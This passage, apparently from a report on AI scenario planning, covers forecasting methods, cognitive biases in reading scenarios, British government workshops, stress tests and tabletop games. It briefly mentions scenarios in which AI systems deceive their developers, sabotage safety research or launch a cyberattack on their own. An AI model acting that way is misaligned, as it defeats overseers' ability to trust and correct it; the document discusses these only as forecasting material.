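It is easier to attach probabilities to scenarios that differ along a single scale, because the scale can be divided into bands that do not overlap. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* describes three courses of AI progress over 36 months that differ only in speed, and has a chapter on "Drivers & probabilities". The five British scenarios differ on six axes, so they cannot be divided in this way.

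### The most likely year and the median

Dates cause a similar confusion. Take these invented chances for the year in which someone first builds AGI:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that year | 5% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 49% |
| Chance by the end of that year | 5% | 20% | 33% | 43% | 51% | – |

If no later year has a chance above 15%, the mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the first year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The two differ because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take decades, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side. Even though 2027 is the most likely single year, there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives later.

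The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. In two-year blocks, 2026–27 has a 20% chance and 2028–29 has 23%, so the most likely period moves later although none of the estimates has changed.

*AI 2027* had this problem. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they do not know when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The forecasts published with the story already gave later medians, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland, but these were in a supplement, while the mode was in the title. Putting a table like the one above on the first page would have prevented most of the confusion. The team now revises its forecasts regularly, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)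 reports that the timelines have become slightly shorter.

### Experts' weights on described futures

Several methods combine scenarios with probabilities, and each makes a different kind of uncertainty visible.

| Method | What people estimate | Uncertainty it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on described futures | How likely the world is to resemble each description | Which broad outcome to expect, and how much experts disagree about it |
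| Question clusters | Answers to near-term questions on which the scenarios differ | Which scenario current events favour |
| Conditional trees | The chance of a later outcome, for each answer to an earlier question | Which open question matters most to the outcome |
| Scenario workshop | Their own forecast, if someone else's scenario came true up to a certain stage | Where two people's expectations diverge |

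The largest effort of the first kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the early results and an analysis of 1.7 million words of explanation from the participants.

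One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. The average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

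The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, called these figures the chances of each scenario. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointed out that the question instead asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress.

The expected share of panellists who choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that the panel as a whole chooses it. One expert might be certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both would answer 23%, but only the second gives the scenario a 23% chance of being the panel's verdict, because the first is sure that most panellists will choose something else. By December the corrected wording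 was circulating, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quoted the figures as expected shares of panellists.

The forum post also objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Panellists have to pick the best match, so someone who expects AI to stand still must also choose "slow". The institute answered that its panellists understand this, and that it did not design the question for extreme outcomes. That is fair, but the 28% therefore includes the possibility of a plateau and can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

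The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey question, from April and May 2026, on how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question uses a scale with clearer steps, the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
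|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below (credit cards are at 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

(The first row is what remains after subtracting the published figures from 100%.)

These levels do not overlap, so the weights are ordinary probabilities, although deciding in 2040 whether AI has mattered as much as electricity will take some judgement. Over nine months, the average level expected rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times. Although these average shifts were small, 15% of those participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

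The survey also put the experts' median date for AGI at 2050, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For someone who gives that assumption an 80% chance, a conditional median of 2050 means only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median is later.

Averages can also hide whether people are unsure or disagree with each other. The average is 50% if everybody on a panel says 50%, but also if half say 0% and half say 100%. Murphy and colleagues find that roughly half of the variation comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects an event in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance within each forecast is 25, and the variance between the two central dates is also 25. A chart showing only the two central dates would leave out the experts' own uncertainty,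 which is half of the total variance.

### Clusters of early-warning questions

A forecast for 2040 cannot be checked soon enough to help anyone choose a policy in 2027. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, proposed a way to deal with this problem. Planners write contrasting scenarios, then look for groups of short-range questions whose answers would indicate which scenario is unfolding. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer and revise their estimates as news comes in.

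Near-term forecasts can imply a weight for each scenario. Suppose there are two scenarios, one fast and one slow, and a question has a chance F of a "yes" in the fast scenario and S in the slow one. If forecasters now give a "yes" a chance P, they implicitly put a weight of (P − S) / (F − S) on the fast scenario and the rest on the slow one.

| Will this happen in the next 12 months? | If fast | If slow | Current forecast | Implied weight on fast |
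|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at least triple | 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| An AI company reports that its agents do most of its research engineering | 80% | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| The largest cloud companies cut spending on data centres | 10% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The answers to the first two questions favour the fast scenario, but the answer to the third conflicts with them. Either the forecasters have been careless, or they expect a future missing from the set, in which AI improves quickly while investors lose patience. The main reason to ask several questions is that a single one could not have revealed this conflict. The method can show that a set of scenarios is bad, although it cannot fix the set.

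The weak point is the middle of the table, where someone has to estimate how likely each event would be in each scenario. Those estimates are as subjective as weights assigned directly to the scenarios, but they are easier to argue about, and the 12-month forecasts can be scored a year later.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop where professional forecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI risk and policy. About 20 people took part, but each question drew only five or six answers on average. The organisers rate the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate, so a few more participants could have moved the medians noticeably.

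### Forecasts that depend on something else

To build a conditional tree, forecasters start with the outcome people care about and estimate how its probability would change with the answer to an earlier question. Each answer becomes a branch, which can divide again. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered conditional questions. For example, they estimated how likely the rate of AI progress is to more than triple if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

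A hypothetical example shows what such a question adds. One forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI matches the researchers, a 40% chance of the acceleration if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. Another forecaster's figures are 10%, 75% and 5%, which also give 12%. Although the totals are the same, if AI does match the researchers, the first forecaster's probability of the acceleration will rise to 40% and the second's to 75%. A policymaker who had asked only for the totals would not have expected this difference. METR wanted to use the pilot to find disagreements like this one and to learn how to interpret its own test results.

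Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made too little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their own actions would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which show how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. They think planners should use forecasts to help structure scenarios rather than tune a policy to a single number. Conditional forecasts also address much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection, since they don't have to predict what governments will decide.

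Attaching probabilities to scenarios brings a problem of its own, because governments act for reasons. In an invented case, the next AI systems have a 30% chance of being dangerous and a 70% chance of being manageable, and nobody knows yet which they will be.

| | Dangerous systems | Manageable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign a safety treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a disaster without the treaty | 50% | 5% |
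| Chance of a disaster with the treaty | 30% | 3% |

The treaty cuts the risk of a disaster by two fifths, whether the systems are dangerous or manageable. But governments mostly sign when the systems are dangerous, so the chance of a disaster is 22% if they sign and 12% if they don't. A minister who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the treaty raises the risk. To be useful for a decision, the question has to hold the danger constant, for example by asking about dangerous and manageable systems separately.

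Forecasters can also make estimates conditional on the opening of someone else's scenario. Lifland helped run a workshop where each participant wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then read each other's scenarios and estimated their median date for superintelligence if a scenario came true up to a given stage. They made similar conditional estimates of the chance that humanity loses control and the chance of a good future.

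A reader's median date for superintelligence might be 2040. It would stay at 2040 if the first two stages of a colleague's scenario happened, but move to 2029 if the third did too. The two can then discuss the third stage instead of arguing about superintelligence. Kokotajlo recommends comparing rival scenarios date by date, and this method adds a number that shows how much each difference matters.

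Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents thought the workshop was a good use of their time, but most participants got more out of the writing than the discussion. Romeo Dean helped run a modified version for a student group. Its organisers dropped the estimates about other people's scenarios and thought this improved the session. The students instead forecast scores on seven AI benchmarks, which were too many for the time available.

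## How scenarios change what readers believe

Reading a scenario can make people think an outcome is more likely, even when the text offers no new evidence for it. This is a problem for writers who want to inform readers about AI without convincing them of more than the research supports. The usual remedy is to present several contrasting scenarios, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

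### Adding a cause to a forecast

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 people took part in an experiment. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because it is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

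The forecasters did the same with a question about oil, and 245 Canadian students did it with a question about a flood.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

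(The estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Each group saw only one version of the question. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group therefore had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The post also invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

A motive has the same effect as a cause. Another group of students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. Only 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict, but this rose to 50% when the killing was described as a way to stop the employee talking to the police. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems deceive their developers because they have acquired goals of their own. That motive makes the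 deception easier to believe, although it also makes the claim more specific.

These results show that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who saw only the suspension may have forgotten about Poland, and the students may have forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods. A minister who has never considered that an AI system might sabotage safety research will give the idea almost no weight until somebody describes it. A higher estimate after reading a scenario can therefore be a correction, an error or both. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the new estimates with what later happened across many questions.

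### Imagining, splitting and absorption

One explanation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested this on 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the win–loss record they predicted.

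Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. If the same is true of AI, a vivid scene can shift opinion whether or not there is a good technical argument behind it. Readers of *AI 2027* could change their view of the future without opening its supporting forecasts. This is a large extrapolation from undergraduates thinking about an election, but later research is consistent with it. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when offered the chance, and imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect.

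Another explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a suspension of relations would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both. They start from the first figure, which is high, and don't reduce it enough. The same mistake makes a plan with several likely steps look safer than it is, because it could fail in many ways that are each improbable. A scenario about rapid AI progress describes one path, but a delay might come from a court ruling, a shortage of electrical transformers or a fire at a chip factory, and none of these alone would make a convincing plot.

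Splitting the future into separate stories causes a further distortion. Philip Tetlock reported in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that scenario exercises led political experts to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Each possibility seemed more likely once they had thought it through. Suppose a reader goes through the OECD's four classes one at a time and gives these invented answers:

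| Class | Reader's estimate | Scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 20% | 14% |
| Progress slows | 45% | 32% |
| Progress continues | 50% | 36% |
| Progress accelerates | 25% | 18% |
| Total | 140% | 100% |

Dividing each answer by 1.4 brings the total to 100%, but it doesn't correct the individual answers. If the reader gave "progress accelerates" 25% only because its description was the most exciting, that scenario is still rated too high relative to the others after scaling. Organisers of a later forecasting tournament trained participants to generate more possible futures and warned them against totals above 100%.

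Asking for counts instead of percentages helps readers avoid judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. Researchers asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% made the mistake. When students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%. A scenario's publisher could likewise ask readers to picture 100 possible futures and estimate how many have AI systems automating coding by 2030, and in how many of those one company also has a long lead.

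Absorption in the story may also affect what readers believe, because someone who wants to know what happens next has less attention left for asking whether it would happen. The experiments above provide little evidence about this, since most of their scenarios were a sentence long. *AI 2027* is much longer, so its effect could be stronger than any in the table from 1982. It could also be weaker, because a long text gives a sceptical reader more to object to.

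### Reading one scenario or several

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), one of the most cited articles on the method, Schoemaker thought planners could use one bias to counter another. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, but a detailed scenario makes an unfamiliar outcome seem more likely than it should, so it may lead them to widen the ranges they forecast. His business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after using scenarios. However, he had no control group, so they might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

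In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 participants read zero, one or two scenarios and then made forecasts for the next 50 years on subjects such as world population. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

The two results may be compatible, because confidence and the width of a range are different measurements. A person can widen an estimate from "between 10 and 12 billion" to "between 9 and 14 billion" and feel surer of it, having heard reasons for both ends. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. Anyone who tests an AI scenario set by asking readers how sure they are could miss its intended benefit.

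Two other experiments are more favourable to scenario planning. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that no longer worked. Considering several scenarios helped them switch by making them believe in a new strategy, but how much it helped depended on how well they had been doing.

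Students in a laboratory have little at stake and few settled opinions, unlike most officials who read about AI. The best evidence on how scenarios affect experienced people comes from freight planning. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners.

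Within each type of organisation, the researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts first said which investments they would make and how sure they were. They then read their scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it in a group and voted on which investments it would make useful or wasteful. After that, they answered the first questions again. After lunch they saw the videos for all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted and answered the questions a third time.

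After one scenario, opinions tended to move in its direction. At an ocean port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements about investments. The changes favoured the investment 63% of the time when the group had found it useful in its scenario, 31% when the group had found it wasteful, and 47% overall. This may partly reflect experts staying consistent with their own votes, since they had voted on what was useful shortly before. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37% of their judgements. That is partly because the scale leaves no room for them to become more certain, but it also suggests that a single scenario does little to change firm views.

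After all the scenarios, the picture was different:

| Workshop and measure | Before any scenario | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean port: average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| State transport department: share of answers "highly certain" | 46% | 46% |
| Federal agency: share choosing the least flexible option | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency: share choosing the second most flexible option | 12% | 23% |
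| Federal agency: share choosing the most flexible option | 7% | 11% |

In both workshops that measured confidence, the average hardly moved, although more than half of the individual judgements changed. The experts also shifted towards more flexible options. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a type of infrastructure and choose the projects later. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts still preferred to build because American infrastructure was in such poor condition.

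None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some people change their answers whenever they get the same questionnaire twice, so the number of changed judgements overstates the scenarios' effect. The figures on flexibility come from just 27 experts who each made 13 choices, but the statistical test treated all 351 choices as independent. The federal agency's experts weren't asked again after their first scenario, so it is unknown whether one scenario would have had the same effect as several.

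A single storyline and a contrasting set of scenarios therefore seem to affect readers differently, but a set may help more by changing which plans people choose than by changing how sure they feel. After reading the five British scenarios, an official might be as confident as before about AI in 2030 and still prefer a two-year software contract to a ten-year one. That change would be worthwhile, but a survey of her beliefs would not detect it.

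A set of scenarios also carries over any bias in the group that wrote it. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first saw real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views dramatically changed how they saw the future and what scenarios they developed. A workshop on AI that opens with an hour on cyberattacks will probably produce different scenarios from one that opens with an hour on drug discovery, even if the same people attend. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, by Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, describes a pressing need for evidence that tools like scenario planning work.

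### British workshops with members of the public

The Government Office for Science commissioned a study of how people outside government reacted to its 2023 scenarios. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online.

Participants began by discussing how much weight to give safety, capability, use and constraints in the future of AI. The organisers had widened "constraints" to include regulation and law. The participants then read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed the risks, benefits and plausibility of each, and revisited their priorities. In the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' analysis and discussed who should act on it and how.

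They agreed that safety mattered most. They wanted AI to be useful, but only if safety measures came before further gains in capability. They held government and regulators responsible for both safety and jobs. Their main hope for AI was in medicine.

| 2023 scenario | How plausible participants found it | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible, and some thought it had begun | Accidents and misuse |
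| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable | Job losses and inequality |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible, if government regulates badly | Sophisticated fraud and large-scale misuse |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Opinions differed | Loss of human autonomy |
| AI Disappoints | Opinions differed | Wasted money and effort |

The first two scenarios cannot both come true in full, because they have opposite outcomes for access and safety. Participants probably judged each scenario by the part they recognised, job losses in one and criminals in the other, and both seemed likely. This is reasonable, but it means that people who call a scenario "plausible" may be judging only its most memorable element. The officials therefore learn little about whether people accept the combination of outcomes that the officials had carefully checked for consistency.

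Participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits, which the organisers attributed partly to the lack of a favourable future among the scenarios. Facilitators explained at the start and again during the session that this omission was deliberate. Such a warning may not be enough, since Carroll's students also knew they were only imagining an election result. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the study cannot show how much the scenarios added to their worries.

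The same problem affects which scenario they liked best. Participants preferred AI Disappoints because, as one of them put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". But some of them wanted to relax the constraints in that scenario a little to get more out of AI, and others wanted slow progress towards more capable systems, so their preference doesn't show that the public wants AI to fail. They chose the mildest of five difficult futures, none of which had AI that was both capable and well managed. The Augmented Growth scenario of 2026 comes close to this. A new study could show the full 2026 set to half of its participants and the same set without Augmented Growth to the other half, to measure how much the choice of scenarios affects the answers.

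The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and that the participants were not "informed citizens" in the sense used for full public deliberations. With 32 participants, the exercise could reveal concerns that officials had overlooked, but it could not show how common those concerns were. One participant, for example, saw that cheap and expensive versions of AI might divide people by what they can afford.

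### Whether stories make one future look inevitable

*AI 2027* reached far more people than any workshop. In the introduction to *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun describes it as one of the most successful recent examples of writing so viral that it becomes an event in itself. Kokotajlo discussed it on several podcasts, including one hosted by *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. This reach shows that people talked about the story, but not what they believed afterwards. Kokotajlo told Sun that some readers took it as a statement of what will happen, though he thought most did not. His team later added a note about its dates, which suggests that misreadings were common enough to bother them.

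Some critics have a broader complaint. As Sun summarises it, they think *AI 2027* hides how much influence people still have and uses its writers' credentials to make disaster seem inevitable. (A related worry, that such a story could help bring about what it describes, concerns its effect on events.)

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make a similar charge against writing about AI in general. They use the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision, adopted by institutions, of a desirable future that technology is supposed to bring about. They compare three camps through one text each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to develop faster, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is concerned with harm to marginalised communities today.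 In their view, all three camps present the path of AI as predetermined. The first then demands central control, the second rejects regulation, and some members of the third regard reform as hopeless. Debate among these extremes overlooks ordinary democratic choices about where to use AI.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account of the texts only partly supports this charge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for international action to halt or strictly regulate AI development and wants an "off switch", which would make no sense if the outcome were fixed. It treats disaster as the likely result of building superintelligence, but holds that governments can still prevent anyone from building it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable and thinks people can reshape or refuse it. The charge fits government documents better. An earlier study by Bareis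 and Katzenbach, which they cite, found that AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany all portrayed AI as inevitable and disruptive. It also described how such visions lock governments in, because money already spent has to produce a return.

Analysing a text can show how it presents the future, but not what readers conclude from it. A frightening story with a fixed ending might make one reader give up and another write to her member of parliament. Kokotajlo is counting on the second reaction. He told Sun that the more people think about where AI is heading, the more likely they are to avoid the dangers.

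He answers the charge of false certainty with a tree of scenarios that he hopes other writers will extend. The experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek gives reason to doubt that this will work, because their participants were just as confident after two conflicting scenarios as after one. The experiment tested forecasts of statistics, and a story that turns on a human decision may have a different effect, but it isn't safe to assume that a second ending would make readers less overconfident.

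A branching scenario also shows readers a choice only at the points where it branches. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything before the committee's vote, so the reader sees two and a half years of events that nobody prevents, followed by one decision made by a few officials and company leaders. Voters, courts and legislatures play little part. A reader could reasonably finish both endings believing that the outcome is open but that people like her have no influence over it. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team was working on two more endings, which would branch off earlier. Earlier branches answer this criticism better than more endings after the vote would, because they give more people a decision to make while it can still affect the outcome.

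## Testing policies and rehearsing decisions with scenarios

Officials can test an existing plan by supposing that a scenario comes true and working out where the plan would fail, even if they don't believe the scenario. The Government Office for Science calls this a stress test and recommends it to British departments, along with two related exercises.

### Stress tests, backcasting and shocks

In a stress test, a team tests one policy against all five British scenarios of 2026. For each scenario, it asks what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the department would have to start, stop or change today to keep the policy working. Actions that help in several scenarios are candidates for priority. The team also separates what it can do itself from what depends on others.

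A hypothetical scheme to retrain 100,000 office workers for new computer-based jobs would do well in Augmented Growth, because many new jobs appear and people stay involved in most tasks. In Slow Burn, AI mainly displaces junior staff, so many of the training places would stay empty. In Transformation Economy, the scheme would train people for the wrong work, because the new jobs mostly need manual skill, physical presence or human contact. A team that saw these results might start with fewer places and let colleges switch to courses in care or construction later.

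A backcasting exercise might start from the goal that, by 2030, every hospital can change its AI supplier within a month, and then work backwards. Hospitals would have to practise changing suppliers in 2029, so their 2028 contracts would have to let them take their data with them, which would require a common data format in 2027. A five-year exclusive contract signed in 2026 would rule out the goal. The Office asks teams to mark which steps Britain controls and which it can only influence. For example, Britain could set the data format for its own hospitals but could not make an American company keep selling to them.

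Departments can also add a shock to a scenario. The Office suggests asking what happens if a policy that everyone expects to work fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected happens. For example, officials may expect safety checks on AI systems to work, but it may be impossible to evaluate a very general system across all its uses. A shock can also be good news, such as worldwide support for common safety standards, and a department may be just as unprepared for that.

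The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios to health and social care. It assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then compared their effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equity, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to check whether the results were credible.

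This made the scenarios more relevant to health but removed both futures in which AI progress slows. A hospital plan that saves money by training fewer radiologists could succeed in all three remaining scenarios and still fail if the software improves less than expected. Leaving out Open Frontier also removed the scenario in which cheap, widely available AI helps criminals most, although hospitals are an obvious target for cyberattacks. The case study describes the department's method but doesn't report any resulting policy changes.

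### Comparing plans by regret

Suppose a health ministry can build a national AI service all at once or in stages. Each plan has an invented score in each scenario that combines its benefits and costs. The regret, in brackets, is the best score available in that scenario minus the plan's score.

| Plan | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large early investment | 10 (0) | −8 (9) | 9 |
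| Staged investment | 6 (4) | 1 (0) | 4 |

The staged plan is safer because it never does more than 4 points worse than the large investment. Whether it is better on average depends on the probability of fast progress, p. The large investment has an expected score of 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8, and the staged plan has an expected score of 6p + (1 − p) = 5p + 1. These are equal when p = 9/13, so the large investment has the higher expected score if fast progress is more than about 69% likely.

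A ministry can use this threshold to tell when it doesn't need to settle how likely fast progress is. If its advisers' estimates range from 20% to 60%, the staged plan has the higher expected score on every estimate. But if they range from 50% to 90%, the ministry has to decide whom to believe or accept a lower expected score in return for safety.

The choice depends on the scores as much as on the probability of fast progress. If the ministry could sell most of the equipment and lose only 2 points when progress is slow, the large plan's biggest regret would fall to 3, making it the safer choice by this measure. It would also have the higher expected score if the probability of fast progress were above about 43%.

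Comparing plans by regret can also give odd results, because adding an option that the ministry would reject can change which plan it prefers. Suppose somebody adds an enormous plan that scores 16 if progress is fast and −20 if it is slow. Its largest regret is 21, so nobody who wants to limit regret would choose it. But it raises the best score under fast progress from 10 to 16, which increases the staged plan's largest regret to 10, while the large plan's stays at 9. The ministry would then switch to the large plan. Regret is useful for comparing a few serious plans, but an official who controls the list of options can influence the result.

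### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

With two plans and two scenarios, a ministry can do this on paper. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to test plans in a very large number of possible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes described the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a plan under many combinations of assumptions and record every run in which the plan misses its target. They then change the plan to address those failures and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well across most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

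A list of several hundred failed runs is hard to learn from. In *Thinking inside the box* (2010), Bryant and Lempert describe scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that most failed runs share and most successful ones don't. They demonstrate it on a proposed American standard for renewable energy.

Two measures, coverage and density, show how well the conditions describe the failures. Suppose the ministry's staged plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The algorithm finds that 180 of the 1,000 combine slow AI progress with expensive electricity, and that the plan fails in 150 of those. Coverage is the share of all failures that occur under these two conditions, here 75% (150 of 200). Density is the share of futures meeting the conditions in which the plan fails, here 83% (150 of 180). "Slow progress with expensive electricity" is then a scenario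 worth writing up, because this particular plan is weak there.

The British team wrote its scenarios before departments tested their policies. Scenario discovery works in the opposite order, so the choice of futures depends less on what experts find interesting. That choice still depends on the analysts, who decide which assumptions to vary and how far, so the plan's failure in 20% of the runs doesn't mean it has a 20% chance of failing.

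The method also needs a model that connects AI progress to the result the ministry cares about, and no well-tested model of this kind exists. If the simulation doesn't allow for a foreign supplier cutting off access, that risk will never appear, however many futures it runs. A person playing the supplier might quickly think of it.

### Rehearsing with people

In a tabletop exercise, each participant plays a role, such as a president or the head of an AI company, with goals and sometimes private information. A facilitator describes the opening situation. The players negotiate and choose their actions for the next few simulated months, and the facilitator decides what happens as a result and moves the date forward. If an action could fail, such as an attempt to steal a model, the facilitator may assign it a probability of success and roll dice. Someone records what the players did, why they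 did it and what information they lacked. At the end, the players step out of their roles and discuss what surprised them.

The AI Futures Project, which used such games while writing *AI 2027*, also has someone play the AI systems. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) says that the games produce scenarios in which no actor overlooks an obvious opportunity, because each player pursues the goals of one role. A single writer who has to think for Washington, Beijing and three companies can easily forget to have one of them act.

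Intelligence Rising is a game about rival states and companies developing increasingly powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They report that races between the teams were destabilising and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

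RAND's "Day After" exercises put participants in a future crisis and then bring them back to the present to discuss what the government should do now. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes one in which participants play senior national security officials in Washington after a major cyberattack. They have to consider a response before they know whether a hostile state or AI systems acting on their own carried out the attack. The exercise showed how much the response depends on who is responsible. An official who has taken part can go back to work and ask who in the government would investigate such an attack and how long that would take.

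The results of these games are not forecasts. The facilitator's view of AI is built into the rules, so a game in which AI research speeds up fiftyfold within a year isn't evidence that it will. Players make decisions in minutes that would take a government months, and they don't answer to voters or risk losing their jobs. They also tend to be already interested in AI. If 30 of 43 games ended in a treaty, that result would reflect the games' rules and players, and nobody knows how it relates to the chance of a real treaty.

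A single game can still show that an option exists. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, a player proposed a lie detector, which was worth considering even if few other players would have thought of it. But to test a causal claim, such as whether a smaller American lead makes a deal more likely, organisers would have to run many games that differ only in the size of the lead and randomly assign players to them.

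### Scenario scrutiny and AI 2040

People who propose AI policies usually defend them with general arguments. The AI Futures Project asks them to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. It calls this scenario scrutiny, which tests one plan rather than exploring a range of futures as scenario planning does. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether any actor would gain by acting differently.

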